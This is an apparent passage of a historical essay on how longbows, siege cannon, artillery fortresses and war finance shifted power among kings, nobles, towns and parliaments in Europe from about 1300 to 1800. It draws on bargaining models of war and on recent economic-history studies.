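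Rogers's English example is the House of Commons. The first record of the Commons meeting apart from the Lords dates from 1341, soon after English archers had proved themselves in two battles against the Scots and two against the French and their allies. At about the same time, the Commons began to demand political concessions in return for new taxes, and in 1351 Parliament also gained control over wool taxes. In the fifteenth century, men with at least 40 shillings a year from land could vote in county elections. The law required men with the same income to own a bow, and most foot archers came from that class. Rogers cites a voter list from a 1450 election that names 105 ordinary freemen and only 19 men of higher standing.

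His last English example is the revolt of 1381. It began as a protest against poll taxes, which weighed most heavily on the poor. The rebels generally carried longbows, and their leader, Wat Tyler, had served in France. The government gave up the poll tax, though the rebels did not get everything they wanted.

Parliament introduced the 40-shilling rule in 1430 to exclude poorer men who had been voting, so the rule shows that archers' families had the vote but not that they had gained it. The members they elected were usually gentry. The rebels of 1381 also demanded an end to serfdom, which Richard II granted while they were in London and withdrew once they had gone home. His officials then hanged many of their leaders. Armed commoners could apparently frighten the government out of collecting a tax, but they could not hold it to a promise after they dispersed. This is the commitment problem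 from Fearon's model, and the rebels had no standing force to solve it.

Elsewhere, commoners on foot often lost. Rogers can explain the defeat at Cassel because he dates the full development of infantry tactics to later decades. The French victory over the Flemish townsmen at Roosebeke in 1382 is harder for him to explain, because it came more than thirty years after Crécy. By then French men-at-arms usually dismounted to fight, so commoners were not the only ones fighting on foot in close order. Yet Ghent, the leading city in that rebellion, held out behind its walls and in 1385 obtained a peace that confirmed its privileges. Its fortifications and wealth seem to have mattered at least as much as its pikemen. *The End of Europe's Middle Ages* recounts how the peasants of the Jacquerie terrorised the countryside of northern France for two weeks in 1358 before the nobles crushed them. Their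 defeat weakens Rogers's argument less, because France had not trained its peasants as archers or pikemen and these rebels lacked effective leaders.

The most serious rival explanation for the rise of the Commons is that the Crown needed money. Edward III was heavily in debt in 1341 after campaigns in the Low Countries, and an assembly that could refuse taxes had a strong position whatever its voters did in battle. The economic historian Edward Miller noticed that periods of war taxation in early fourteenth-century England coincided closely with constitutional disputes. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* suggests that the growing size and cost of armies affected society more than any particular weapon or tactic did.

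This explanation fits the French Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and townsmen, better than Rogers's does. The Estates first met in 1302, the year of Courtrai, but Rogers dismisses the shared date as little more than a coincidence. After the English captured King John II in 1356, the Estates met in Paris under the cloth merchant Étienne Marcel and forced the king's son to grant them wide powers over taxes and government. They won these powers because the Crown was desperate. By Rogers's own account, France had not developed an effective common infantry. The powers did not last, and Marcel died in 1358.

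Rogers accepts that the need for taxes was at least as important as the need for soldiers, but argues that wealth alone does not protect its owners. A ruler who can safely seize his subjects' money has no reason to make concessions for it, so he asks partly because they can resist. Rogers adds recruitment to Miller's observation, since the same wars required both men and taxes. His argument is persuasive about why rulers negotiate at all, but it does not establish that archers, specifically, decided the outcome in 1341, because landowners could also resist a tax by evading it or by turning to the lords for support. The English Commons may have kept their gains better than the French Estates because their voters had weapons, but England also had long-established county courts and a king who needed money for war year after year.

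Italy is another reason for caution. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano 2021) describes how Italian city-states replaced their citizen militias with foreign mercenaries between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries. They did so even though mercenaries were notoriously treacherous, and in roughly the same period that Flemish and Swiss militias were proving effective.

### Why only England relied on the longbow

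If armed commoners threatened rulers, some rulers may have preferred to leave them unarmed. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, use this idea to explain why France and Scotland kept using the crossbow after the English had repeatedly beaten them with the longbow. A longbow was cheap and easy to make, and a ruler who adopted it had to train large numbers of his subjects. A noble who wanted the throne could then recruit those men for a rebellion. They argue that rulers had to weigh safety from foreign enemies against safety from their own nobles, and that only England was stable enough to choose the better weapon. The danger they describe comes from nobles, whereas Rogers's argument concerns commoners acting for themselves.

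Rogers offers evidence for the theory from France. In 1384 the government of Charles VI banned all games except shooting with the longbow or crossbow. According to the chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins, Charles later gave up the idea of universal training with the bow because the archers together would have been "more powerful than the princes and nobles". Juvénal wrote decades afterwards, so he may have supplied the motive himself, but he evidently expected his readers to find it believable.

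The claim that England was politically stable is harder to accept. When Schneier (2016) drew attention to the theory in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision*, one reader replied with a list of English upheavals that included the barons' revolt against Edward II, the rising of 1381, the overthrow of Richard II in 1399 and the Wars of the Roses. English kings kept requiring archery practice through most of these upheavals. They may have faced fewer rebellions than French kings. The conference version of *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* compares stability, wealth and reliance on missile weapons across countries and over time. But England had enough rebellions to make a cautious king hesitate to arm his subjects.

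Scottish kings also tried to spread archery. According to *Solving the "Longbow Puzzle"*, a thread on a bushcraft forum, James I banned football in 1424 and James II banned football and golf in 1457 so that men would practise archery instead. Both kings had good reason to fear their nobles, some of whom murdered James I in 1437.

Training may be a simpler explanation. Rogers attributes England's supply of archers to decades of almost constant war against the Welsh and the Scots, and notes that France tried several times to produce a comparable force and failed. Even a king who ordered practice could not quickly produce men strong enough to draw a hundred-pound bow. The textbook Macmillan's *The Hundred Years’ War, 1337–1453* says that longbowmen could shoot five times for every crossbow shot, but that even a townsman could master the crossbow's mechanism. Men defending a wall also had less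 need to shoot fast.

The reign of Charles VII of France is hard to reconcile with the theory. Green finds in *Resistance and Rebellion against King Charles VII of France (1422-1461)* that Charles faced persistent and powerful opposition, including large rebellions, even as his power grew. Yet in 1448, eight years after a major revolt by his nobles, he ordered the parishes of France to provide archers and exempted these men from most taxes in return for regular practice. He may have judged the risk acceptable because he already had a permanent paid cavalry and a growing number of siege guns.

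## Siege cannon and the castles of the nobility

Charles VII's siege guns probably worried his nobles more than the king's archers did, because a noble's ability to refuse the king depended largely on his castle. Pierre Dubois, a French royal lawyer of the early fourteenth century, wrote that an army could hardly take a castle within a year, and that even a successful siege cost the king and his subjects more than the place was worth. Commanders therefore tended to accept agreements "unfavorable to the stronger party". Rogers, who quotes the remark, accepts the general point but thinks Dubois exaggerated, since castles often fell within months or even weeks through treachery or tunnelling under the walls.

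A castle could strengthen its owner's bargaining position even if he was likely to lose, because it made attacking him more costly. In the bargaining example, a ruler with a 0.8 chance of winning an estate worth 100, at a cost of 10, would settle for no less than 70. If a long siege raises his cost to 50 and his chance stays at 0.8, fighting is worth only 30 to him, and he may let the owner keep as much as 70. Time also favoured the defender, because a king whose feudal troops owed him forty days' service could run out of soldiers before the garrison ran out of food.

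### How guns became able to break walls

European armies used guns for about a century before the guns could do much damage to castles. When the English besieged Berwick in 1333, their guns knocked down houses and churches in the town, but they still had to starve the defenders out. Gunmakers at first tried to make guns more powerful by making them bigger. By about 1420, one Austrian bombard, a heavy gun that fired stone balls, could shoot a ball weighing more than 1,500 pounds. Yet Rouen held out against many large English bombards for nearly six months in 1418 and 1419, until hunger forced it to surrender.

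Rogers argues that the decisive improvements in siege cannon came between 1400 and 1430, and he calls their effect the Artillery Revolution. The most important was probably the longer barrel. In 1400 the barrel of a large bombard was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide, but by 1430 it was at least three times the ball's width. The burning powder pushed the ball for longer, so it left the gun faster and carried more energy, which rises with the square of speed. Shots also landed closer together, so gunners could hit the same stretch of wall repeatedly.

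Longer barrels also made loading quicker. With a short barrel, the crew had to seal the gas behind the ball, so they closed the powder chamber with a wooden plug, wedged the ball in place, packed wet mud and straw around it and waited for the mud to dry. After the shot they had to let the gun cool. In 1437 a gunner who managed three aimed shots in a day had to make a pilgrimage to Rome, because people thought only the devil could have helped him. A long barrel could lose some gas and still throw the ball hard, so crews could leave out the mud.

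Smiths had made earlier cannon barrels by bending an iron plate into a tube or winding a broad iron band into a coil, but neither method worked above a certain size. Shortly before 1420 they began to lay long iron staves side by side around a cylindrical core and hammer white-hot iron hoops down over them. The hoops shrank as they cooled and gripped the staves tightly, as on a wooden barrel.

This took a great deal of iron, which was becoming cheaper. Smelting used to leave much of the metal in the slag, the waste from the ore. Ironworkers found that if they added limestone, calcium replaced iron in the slag, and they got more metal from the same ore. The method required the hotter blast furnaces that were then spreading in the Low Countries. Rogers estimates that cheaper iron and more experienced gunsmiths together cut the price of cannon, which were sold by weight, by about a third.

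Gunpowder improved in the same years. Makers had sifted saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal together dry, and the mixture tended to separate during transport. Corned powder, which they mixed wet and dried into grains, stayed mixed. It also burned faster, because flame could spread quickly through the gaps between the grains. Some gunners claimed that it was three times as strong as the old kind, while a German handbook of about 1420 described it as only 50 percent stronger. It could burst guns, which is probably why makers reduced the share of saltpetre, even though the recipes of about 1400 had been close to the ideal mixture. Using less saltpetre also made the powder cheaper.

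### What happened at the sieges

In the 1420s chroniclers began to describe garrisons that surrendered because guns had wrecked their defences. At Sainte-Suzanne, in north-western France, the English earl of Salisbury brought down the walls with nine large bombards. In 1430 Burgundian guns forced the castle of Choisy to surrender in a few days.

The port of Harfleur gives the neatest comparison. It resisted the English for over three months in 1440, although sources differ on when that siege began, and surrendered to the French after seventeen days of bombardment in 1449. However, Rogers describes the English siege train of 1440 as relatively weak, whereas Charles VII brought sixteen large bombards. The contrast between the sieges therefore reflects better-funded artillery at least as much as nine years of progress.

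An English document lists a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450, including several that had once taken long sieges to capture. Most surrendered without a siege. This fits the bargaining model well, since a garrison that expects to lose its walls has little reason to hold out until the guns arrive. But the French had destroyed an English field army at Formigny that April, and a garrison with no hope of rescue might have surrendered even to an army with few cannon.

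Some historians, including J. R. Hale, have denied that early guns had much effect on campaigns or on the balance of power. Rogers disputes this, citing witnesses to the change such as the Florentine historian Guicciardini, who wrote that rulers had once been hard to dispossess but now lost the state as soon as they lost the open country. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, agrees that guns shifted power towards those who could afford siege trains, but thinks the feudal order was already giving way to paid, professional forces. In 1442 the French government spent more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows and lances.

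### The Quitzow castles in 1414

One of the best-known defeats of nobles by cannon happened before most of these sieges, in Brandenburg, a poor part of Germany. Jost of Moravia, who ruled Brandenburg from 1397 to 1411, was usually absent and pledged castles to local nobles in return for loans. The brothers Dietrich and Johann von Quitzow acquired several of these castles and fought private wars against towns and neighbours. In 1411 Sigismund, the German king, gave the government of Brandenburg to Frederick of Hohenzollern, burgrave of Nuremberg, partly because he owed Frederick money. Many nobles refused to accept the newcomer.

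Frederick first negotiated with the brothers, and on 4 April 1413 they reached a settlement over the castle of Plaue, according to a document in Riedel's nineteenth-century collection *Geschichte der geistlichen Stiftungen, der adlichen Familien*. The settlement lasted less than a year. In February 1414 Frederick and his allies sent four armies against four castles at once, so that no garrison could help another. Friesack fell first, and Dietrich escaped. A huge gun then bombarded Plaue, and Frederick's side captured Johann as he tried to flee. The main campaign took about three weeks.

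The gun was nicknamed Faule Grete, or "Lazy Grete", because it was so hard to move. Historians usually identify it as a bronze bombard that the Teutonic Order, the crusading order that ruled Prussia, had cast in 1409. It weighed 4.6 tonnes, threw a stone of about 170 kilograms and cost as much as some 1,160 oxen. History Weblog's *The First of Dynasty Enters Berlin* (2014) reprints a colourful account by the Victorian writer Thomas Carlyle, who thought that the landgrave of Thuringia had lent the gun and that Friesack's walls were fourteen feet thick. In either case Frederick had borrowed it, so he could use artillery without a king's revenue.

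He also had a lot of other help, and Deutschlandmuseum's *The Hohenzollerns come to Brandenburg* stresses his alliance with the townspeople and neighbouring princes. Rogers attributes other early successes of artillery to unusually weak defences, as at Berwick in 1405, where part of the wall was so thin that men on either side could join hands through it. If Carlyle's figure is roughly right, Friesack was much stronger than that. Its defenders may have given up because no one could rescue them, as many garrisons did in Normandy.

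Bergstedt, in *›Die Quitzows‹ in Geschichtsschreibung und Literatur*, traces most of the evidence for the brothers' reputation as robbers to Engelbert Wusterwitz, a contemporary who disliked the nobility and whose notes survive only in the works of sixteenth-century historians. Later Prussian writers turned his story into a contest between a good prince and wicked nobles. In 1831 Georg Wilhelm von Raumer objected that the nobles had mostly kept to the law of their time, which allowed feuds. Riedel also prints Dietrich's complaint of 1414 that Frederick had taken the brothers' castles, so Dietrich evidently thought himself the injured party.

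Sigismund made Frederick hereditary margrave and elector in 1415, but feuds continued in Brandenburg, as even the admiring nineteenth-century author Karl Friedrich Klöden conceded. Although the Quitzows lost their strongest castles, they remained landowners in the north-west of the territory for generations.

### Sickingen at Landstuhl

A century later Franz von Sickingen had his own cannon. He was an imperial knight, a minor German noble who recognised no lord except the emperor. He had grown rich by making war on cities and princes and demanding money to stop. In 1518 he extorted 35,000 gulden from Hesse while its ruler, Philip, was still a boy. The following year his troops stood near Frankfurt while the electors chose Charles V as emperor.

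In 1522, with Charles away in Spain, a league of knights elected Sickingen its leader, and he attacked Richard, the archbishop of Trier. Sickingen had about 5,000 infantry, 1,500 cavalry and 36 guns. He sympathised with Martin Luther's reforms and hoped the citizens would turn against their archbishop, but they did not. After a week and five failed assaults, he ran out of gunpowder and withdrew.

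Franz von Sickingen spent the winter in his recently strengthened castle at Landstuhl. He expected it to hold for at least four months, long enough for friends to bring help. In the spring of 1523 Richard, Archbishop of Trier, arrived with two allies, the Count Palatine of the Rhine and Philip of Hesse. Their artillery ruined the defences within about a week and wounded Sickingen, who surrendered and died. That summer the Swabian League, an alliance of princes, nobles and cities including Augsburg and Nuremberg, marched through Franconia and destroyed 23 castles. Its chief targets were the knight Hans Thomas von Absberg, who had been kidnapping travellers from the cities, and the men who sheltered him, some of whom had ties to Sickingen's movement.

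At first sight this looks like the commitment problem, in which a party that is losing strength fights before it gets weaker. The knights had reason to fear the future because their rents were buying less, princes were extending their courts, and mercenary infantry had reduced the knights' value on the battlefield. In 1495 the Imperial Diet, the assembly of the empire's rulers and cities, had also banned the private wars from which many knights profited.

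The timing fits less well with Powell's rule that decline leads to war when it is large and sudden. The knights had been declining for decades, and Sickingen was much stronger in 1522 than he had been ten years earlier. His personal position may have been about to worsen, since the emperor still owed him money for a failed invasion of France in 1521 and the victims of his extortion were growing up and forming alliances. But he also wanted the archbishop's lands, and he attacked when the emperor was away and the Reformation had made bishops unpopular.

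Fearon's other explanation, a disagreement about the odds, accounts for more of what happened. Sickingen misjudged the people of Trier, how quickly the princes would combine, and the strength of his own walls. The last mistake is surprising because he owned 36 guns, though he had just watched his own artillery fail at Trier. The knights' long decline helps explain why so many were willing to join him, but probably not why he went to war that year.

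The imperial knights kept their independence after their defeat. The emperor protected their special status, which lasted until the early nineteenth century, because he found them useful as a counterweight to the princes. Sickingen's sons recovered much of the family's property about twenty years after his death. The knights now relied on the emperor to protect the independence their castles had once helped them defend, though many also served princes as officials and commanders.

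### Fortresses that few nobles could afford

Military engineers were already designing walls to withstand cannon. Medieval walls were tall, to keep attackers from climbing them, and fairly thin, so they were easy to hit and likely to collapse. Italian engineers replaced them with low, very thick banks of earth faced with masonry, behind a wide ditch. Earth absorbed shot that would have cracked stone, and a slope of earth beyond the ditch hid most of the wall from the besiegers' guns.

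Engineers also changed the shape of the wall, because defenders on a round tower could not see or shoot at the ground directly in front of it. They built bastions, four-sided platforms that jutted out from the corners and came to a point. Guns on the side of each bastion could fire along the face of the next, hitting attackers at the wall from the flank. Historians call the design the *trace italienne*, or artillery fortress. Rogers dates its full effect to between the 1520s and the 1540s, when sieges became long again and battles less common.

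Such a fortress was extremely expensive. In 1542 the pope gave up a plan to surround Rome with eighteen bastions after a single one had cost 44,000 ducats. Siena started to modernise its defences in 1553, ran short of money before it had finished, and surrendered in 1555. Antwerp built a circuit of bastions in the middle of the century for roughly a million florins.

Rich cities could pay for ramparts that withstood cannon because they could tax trade, borrow against future taxes and share the cost among many people. A town one kilometre square with 10,000 inhabitants would need 4 kilometres of wall, or 40 centimetres per person. A castle 50 metres square with a household of 50 would need only 200 metres, but that is 4 metres per person. The castle's owner could not save money by scaling down the ramparts, which had to be thick enough to stop a cannonball and wide enough to carry heavy guns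 however few people lived behind them. He would also need gunners and a large garrison.

A few great nobles had modern fortresses of their own. The prince of Condé, a cousin of the French king, owned one at Montrond in central France, and royal troops needed almost a year to take it in 1651 and 1652. Defenders had regained their advantage over attackers, but mostly rulers, cities and a handful of very rich families benefited.

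### Richelieu's order and the Fronde

In July 1626 Louis XIII of France and his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, ordered the demolition of fortifications that did not guard a frontier. Louis had just arrested his half-brother, the governor of Brittany, on suspicion of conspiracy. Japan's rulers had imposed limits on castles in 1615.

The order to demolish old castles made sense because cannon had not made them useless. A medieval wall could still stop men without heavy guns, including tax collectors, rival nobles and most local troops. During the French Wars of Religion (1562–1598), armed bands had used such castles as bases, and the king could not send his siege train to all of them. An old castle therefore still gave its owner some bargaining power, because he could force the government to bring heavy guns. Demolition removed that power cheaply. It also saved the crown from paying for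 garrisons and pleased townspeople and villagers who had suffered from the soldiers inside.

Officials carried out the order unevenly, and many owners kept their houses and estates. Towns with modern defences were harder to subdue. The Protestant port of La Rochelle held out against Richelieu for more than a year in 1627 and 1628, until starvation had killed a large part of its people. The king then had its walls razed as well.

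The Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653 while Louis XIV was a child, showed how little the great nobles now depended on family castles. It began with a dispute between the government and the judges of the Paris high court, largely over taxes. Condé, one of France's best generals, later led the rebel princes. His castle at Montrond was useful, but his strength came mainly from regiments that followed him, towns whose governors were his allies, and eventually Spanish support. He owed most of these to offices the crown had given him and his friends. The princes quarrelled, and the government won some of them back with pardons and favours. Condé fought for Spain until the peace of 1659, when Louis let him return and recover his property. In 1668 he commanded the king's invasion of Franche-Comté, on France's eastern border.

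### What nobles kept

Condé returned on unusually generous terms, but they were of a familiar kind. French nobles kept their estates and the dues their peasants owed them. They were generally exempt from the taille, the main direct tax, at least on land they farmed themselves. The king appointed them provincial governors, bishops and members of his household, and gave pensions to those he favoured most. A noble at court could obtain posts for his relatives and clients, so attendance there could be worth more to him than a garrison at home.

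The army was the other great source of employment for nobles. French kings had paid noble horsemen in permanent companies since Charles VII's time, and Peifer describes how nobles all over western Europe adapted to the new kind of war by becoming officers. The French army grew from a wartime maximum of about 50,000 men in the mid-sixteenth century to about 400,000 at the end of the seventeenth, and Rogers notes that almost all of the additional men were commoners. As late as 1775, the French forces had only 20,000 to 25,000 nobles, even counting the navy and retired officers. Nobles remained a small minority but held most of the commands.

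Kings paid more than was necessary to prevent rebellion. As in the bargaining example, a ruler who needs a service may pay for it even when the elite can no longer resist him. Nobles could recruit from among their tenants, and officers often spent their own money on their companies. Nobles were also used to giving orders, and few other people were. Even with these payments, they were in a weaker position than they had been with castles. A baron who fell out with his king in 1300 could shut himself in his castle, but a king could take away an officer's or courtier's post and income with a single letter.

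### Marriage, inheritance and purchase

Rogers credits the Artillery Revolution with much of the unification of France and Spain, but many of the largest gains came through marriage, inheritance or purchase. Castile and Aragon were united through the marriage of Isabella and Ferdinand in 1469. The French crown bought the Dauphiné in 1349 and inherited Provence in 1481 under the will of its last count. When Charles the Bold of Burgundy died in battle in 1477 without a son, Louis XI claimed his duchy. Even Frederick owed his position in Brandenburg to a grant from a king who was in debt to him.

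The objection is strong for the great principalities, but kings often combined marriage with force. French troops invaded Brittany in the 1480s and took several of its fortified towns before Anne, its duchess, married Charles VIII in 1491. Without those defeats she would probably have married someone else. Louis XI also had to send an army to enforce his claim to Burgundy. Artillery made it harder for the people of a territory to refuse a king's legal claims.

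Rogers's clearest cases are conquests from other rulers. The French took Normandy and Guyenne from the English, and Ferdinand and Isabella needed about 180 guns and ten years to take Granada from its Muslim rulers. These conquests do not prove that cannon subdued the king's own barons, many of whom were serving in his army for pay. Rogers also describes a cycle in which guns brought territory, territory brought taxes, and taxes bought more guns. But the money may have come first, since Charles VII was already collecting regular taxes before his most successful sieges.

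Germany and Italy are the strongest evidence that cannon alone did not produce strong kingdoms. Their craftsmen were among the best gunmakers in Europe and their cities were among the first to buy guns, yet both remained divided until the nineteenth century. German cannon helped destroy the castles of the Quitzows and the Franconian knights, but the princes and cities that had paid for the guns kept the power they gained.

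## Who paid for war in early modern Europe

Charles VII of France could pay for his siege guns because he had already made one of his taxes permanent. In 1439 the Estates-General agreed to a taille for the war against England, and after 1440 Charles kept collecting it without asking the full assembly again. In 1445 he used the money to set up a standing army, kept and paid in peace as well as war. He gave fifteen captains a company of 100 "lances" each and dismissed many of the other bands, which had been living by plunder. A lance was an armoured horseman with two mounted archers and three attendants, so the companies had about 9,000 people, not all of whom fought.

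The ordinance of 1439 also forbade lords to raise troops without the king's permission or to levy a taille of their own, which helped provoke the nobles' revolt of 1440. Charles defeated the rebels, but nobles also had reasons to accept the new system, including their exemption from the taille and the paid posts in the companies. The diplomat Philippe de Commynes wrote about fifty years later that the great lords let Charles tax at will because he promised them pensions from the money raised on their lands.

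The commoners who paid for the army got much less in return. Charles's son Louis XI more than tripled the taille. After Louis died, the Estates-General of 1484 persuaded the new government to cut it by more than half, but they could not hold later kings to the lower figure. Some provinces, such as Languedoc, had their own assemblies and continued to bargain over their share.

### When money decides who wins

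Few other rulers could easily copy Charles, because nobles, towns and provincial officials already collected much of the revenue that a king might want. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth 2015) models when a king gains by taking over this revenue. Each country in the model consists of many districts, each taxed by a local power holder who keeps the proceeds. Traders who work across two districts pay twice, which reduces trade. If the king takes over a district's taxes, trade grows and he gains revenue, but first he has to defeat or buy off the power holder. He begins where resistance is weakest, so each further district costs him more, and the cost rises faster in a divided country.

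Two such kings may then go to war. Each spends his current revenue on the fighting, and the winner takes the later revenue of both countries. The odds depend partly on how much money matters in war. If the armies are equal in size but one king has twice the other's revenue, the richer king in the model wins half the time when money makes no difference, two-thirds of the time when it matters moderately, and eight-ninths of the time when it matters a great deal.

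If money has little effect on who wins a war, the threat of war discourages a king from building up his taxes. Higher taxes hurt him politically at home, and after spending the proceeds on the war he may still lose everything to a poorer enemy. In the model's two-thirds case, two identical countries that are certain to fight each raise half the revenue they would raise in lasting peace. War makes them collect more than in peace only if money matters even more than in the eight-in-nine case.

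Neighbouring countries usually differ in cohesion and wealth. When money is important enough in war, the king of a cohesive country has good reason to centralise taxation, because he can raise money easily and expects to win. The king of a divided country would have to fight his own nobles for a poor chance of victory abroad, so he centralises less and stops competing. The richer king is the likely attacker when money matters a lot, but when it matters little the poorer king has more to gain from war, because he has a fair chance of taking his neighbour's revenue.

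Gennaioli and Voth assume that each power holder is too small to affect the outcome, so nobles in their model never combine against the king or rally to him. They acknowledge that larger power holders would complicate the analysis. In Poland and England, however, nobles did act together through their assemblies. The model therefore explains why kings wanted central taxes better than it explains the terms on which they got them.

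### Battles and tax records

Gennaioli and Voth think money became decisive in early modern European wars because of larger armies, constant drill and the cost of artillery fortresses. To test this, they compared the revenues of the two sides in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue did not improve its chances. After 1650 the richer side won more often, and its chance of victory was up to three times that of the poorer side. Differences in population did not consistently affect the result.

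The graphs are more convincing than the regressions. Only 257 battles had enough data for the main regressions, and the separate estimate for the years before 1650 uses 38. That estimate is smaller than the one for later years, but so imprecise that the two could easily be the same. The article calls the later estimate highly significant, but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest of the usual thresholds. Battles are also an odd measure of success in a period of long sieges. Gennaioli and Voth themselves quote the soldier Roger Boyle, who wrote in the 1670s that "you will have 20 sieges for one battell".

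Tax revenues diverged widely between 1500 and the 1780s. Around 1500, the average person in England paid the central government the equivalent of 1.5 days of a town worker's wages each year. By the 1780s this had risen to 15.5 days. In the Ottoman Empire it slipped from 1.7 days to 1.5, partly because private tax farmers and local notables kept some of what the sultan's subjects paid before it reached the treasury. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5 per cent of it in 1780.

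The model predicts that divided countries will fall behind once money matters in war. Gennaioli and Voth measured division by a country's area, its ethnic mix and the number of separate states on its territory in 1300, and looked for fifty-year periods in which taxes fell relative to wages. Among divided countries this happened in one period in eight before 1650 and one in three afterwards. Among cohesive countries it never happened before 1650 and happened in one period in eight afterwards. These proportions come from few cases, as the related regressions have only 53 observations, 19 of them for divided countries. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the data fit their theory, not proving that military change caused the divergence.

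### Kings who spent and parliaments that could refuse

A king who needed more money usually had to ask an assembly for it. In *Window of Opportunity*, Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2023) argue that this was because medieval rulers had no tax officials of their own and relied on lords and self-governing towns to collect taxes. In the 44 monarchies they studied, no ruler created a parliament before he had self-governing towns, and once he had them, frequent war made a parliament more likely.

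Parliaments could refuse taxes, but kings decided how to spend them. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025) argue in *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* that this division led to deadlock. Members of a parliament could not audit the king's accounts, so they might vote money for defence and see him spend it on a claim to a distant throne. Expecting this, they often refused. The king could not simply order the tax, because the people who had refused it would have had to collect it. The deadlock could be disastrous once victory depended on cash, though it had done less harm when lords still brought their own men to war.

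A country could end the deadlock by removing either parliament's veto over taxes or the king's control of spending. Cox and colleagues traced both kinds of reform in 101 territories belonging to nine western European monarchies. By 1789 the king controlled both taxing and spending in more than half of these territories. Parliament controlled both in 10 per cent, and the rest, mostly on the edges of their monarchies, still divided the two powers. Kings did better because each could act alone and reform one territory at a time, while the defenders of a parliament had to organise. Parliaments won control of spending in the northern Netherlands, England, Ireland and Scotland, in each case after a revolt or revolution.

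The link with war is fairly strong. If a king had been at war throughout the previous ten years, the chance of an attempt to weaken a territory's parliament was 3.6 percentage points higher each year than if he had been at peace. For a territory that otherwise faced no chance of an attempt, that would mean a 31 per cent chance of at least one over a decade. Cox and colleagues count failed attempts that caused a tax rebellion, so the estimate covers some failures as well as successes. About four in five of the territories were French or Spanish, so the results depend heavily on those two monarchies.

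### What German citizens got for their taxes

Taxpayers often did better in towns than in kingdoms. Dortmund ran up heavy debts during a siege of 20 months in 1388 and 1389 and paid them off with special taxes on wealth. The citizens revolted, and in 1400 the council admitted six of their representatives.

Becker, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Wars, Taxation and Representation*, examined whether war regularly had this effect, using records of 2,340 German towns between 1290 and 1710. Elected councils might themselves have made war more or less likely, so the researchers needed a cause of war unrelated to town government. They used the sex of nobles' first children. Most German noble families preferred male heirs, so a firstborn daughter could encourage rivals to challenge the succession. The researchers divided the map into squares of one degree of latitude by one of longitude and identified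 the noble with the most family ties in each. If that noble's first child was a girl, the square was 22.8 percentage points more likely to see war in the following decade than if the child was a boy.

Each war that resulted made citizens 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to elect the council without interference from their lord, a large increase given how rare such elections were. Each war also added about two council members and made craftsmen's or merchants' guilds 13 percentage points more likely to have seats. Towns at war were more likely to adopt taxes on income, wealth and inheritance, and they tended to keep them afterwards.

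A firstborn daughter might also have weakened a lord without causing a war, and townspeople could have used his weakness to demand concessions. Becker and colleagues found no effect on revolts inside towns, which makes this less likely, but they accept that their results may reflect threats to a ruler in general. It is also hard to separate the effect of paying for war from the effect of fighting in it. Craft guilds won nearly all the new guild seats, and in many towns guildsmen both paid taxes and defended the walls. As in Flanders, their military role may have strengthened their claim to seats.

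The towns' success did not last everywhere. Becker and colleagues found that from the seventeenth century, but not before, territories with stronger tax systems were more likely to expand. Princes wanted to use the towns' tax methods without allowing the towns' independence, and Brandenburg's rulers were among the most successful at this.

### Taxes in return for power over peasants

Frederick William, who became elector of Brandenburg in 1640, inherited a small territory that the Thirty Years' War had ruined. He wanted a permanent army, and the nobles who dominated his diet did not want to pay for one. In 1653 they granted him 530,000 thalers over six years. In return he confirmed their freedom from most taxes and their control over the peasants on their estates. Where serfdom was customary, a peasant who claimed to be free now had to prove it.

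Historians such as F. L. Carsten have treated this as the founding bargain of the Prussian state, in which nobles gave up power over the government in return for power over their peasants. William Hagen argued in 1989 that the agreement mostly restated rights the lords already claimed. The war had killed so many people that lords were competing for labour, and peasants could often get easier terms whatever the law said. If he is right, the nobles got less for their veto than the document suggests.

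The elector spent the grant on troops and then used them to escape the agreement's limits. When war broke out between Sweden and Poland in 1655, he greatly enlarged the army and collected taxes that the diet had not approved. He never called a full diet again. In the duchy of Prussia, where the assembly resisted longer, he imprisoned one of its leaders for life and had agents kidnap another from Warsaw, whom he executed in 1672. This is a simple case of Fearon's commitment problem, since the diet had paid for the army that let the elector tax without its consent.

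Nobles still benefited from the arrangement. Peasants paid most of the direct tax that supported the army. Townspeople paid a separate tax on goods, and collecting it gave the elector's officials growing control over town government. By the eighteenth century nobles also held most officers' posts. The army grew from about 37,000 men in 1700 to 181,000 in 1780. After Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, it more than doubled the taxes there, replacing private tax collectors with salaried officials and abolishing the local assembly.

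### Parliament's army

English landowners had seen James II use the generous revenues that Parliament granted him for life in 1685 to keep about 20,000 soldiers. He lost his throne in 1688, when William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, landed with an army and many of James's officers changed sides.

Parliament did not repeat the mistake with William. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to levy taxes, or to keep a standing army in peacetime, without Parliament's consent. The Mutiny Act allowed officers to punish mutiny and desertion by court martial, but only for a few months at a time, so William had to ask Parliament to renew it. Parliament also granted him the customs duties for only four years and began to specify how he could spend much of the money it voted. When the war with France ended in 1697, Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men and made him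 send home his Dutch guards.

In return, landowners taxed themselves heavily. During the 1690s they voted a tax on rents of up to four shillings in the pound (20 percent), a high rate for the time but far below the top rates of the twentieth-century world wars. They kept assessment in the hands of local gentry, who tended to undervalue their neighbours' land. In the eighteenth century Parliament relied more on taxes on beer, salt and other goods, which ordinary people paid, though most could not vote.

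The English agreement fits an extension of Gennaioli and Voth's model in which a king shares tax revenue with local power holders. Sharing reduces their resistance, so he may collect more in total despite keeping a smaller share. But paying taxes was not enough to win the landowners control of spending. They needed a foreign prince with an army to remove James, and William needed English money for his war against Louis XIV. Because Louis wanted to restore James, the landowners also had good reason to fear losing that war.

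### Nobles who would not pay

Polish nobles had a stronger position than English nobles. They elected their kings and controlled the Sejm, or parliament. From 1652, a single deputy could break up a session and cancel its decisions. The nobles refused to give the crown permanent power to tax. In 1717 the Sejm limited the army to 24,000 men, and the treasury could not pay for even that many.

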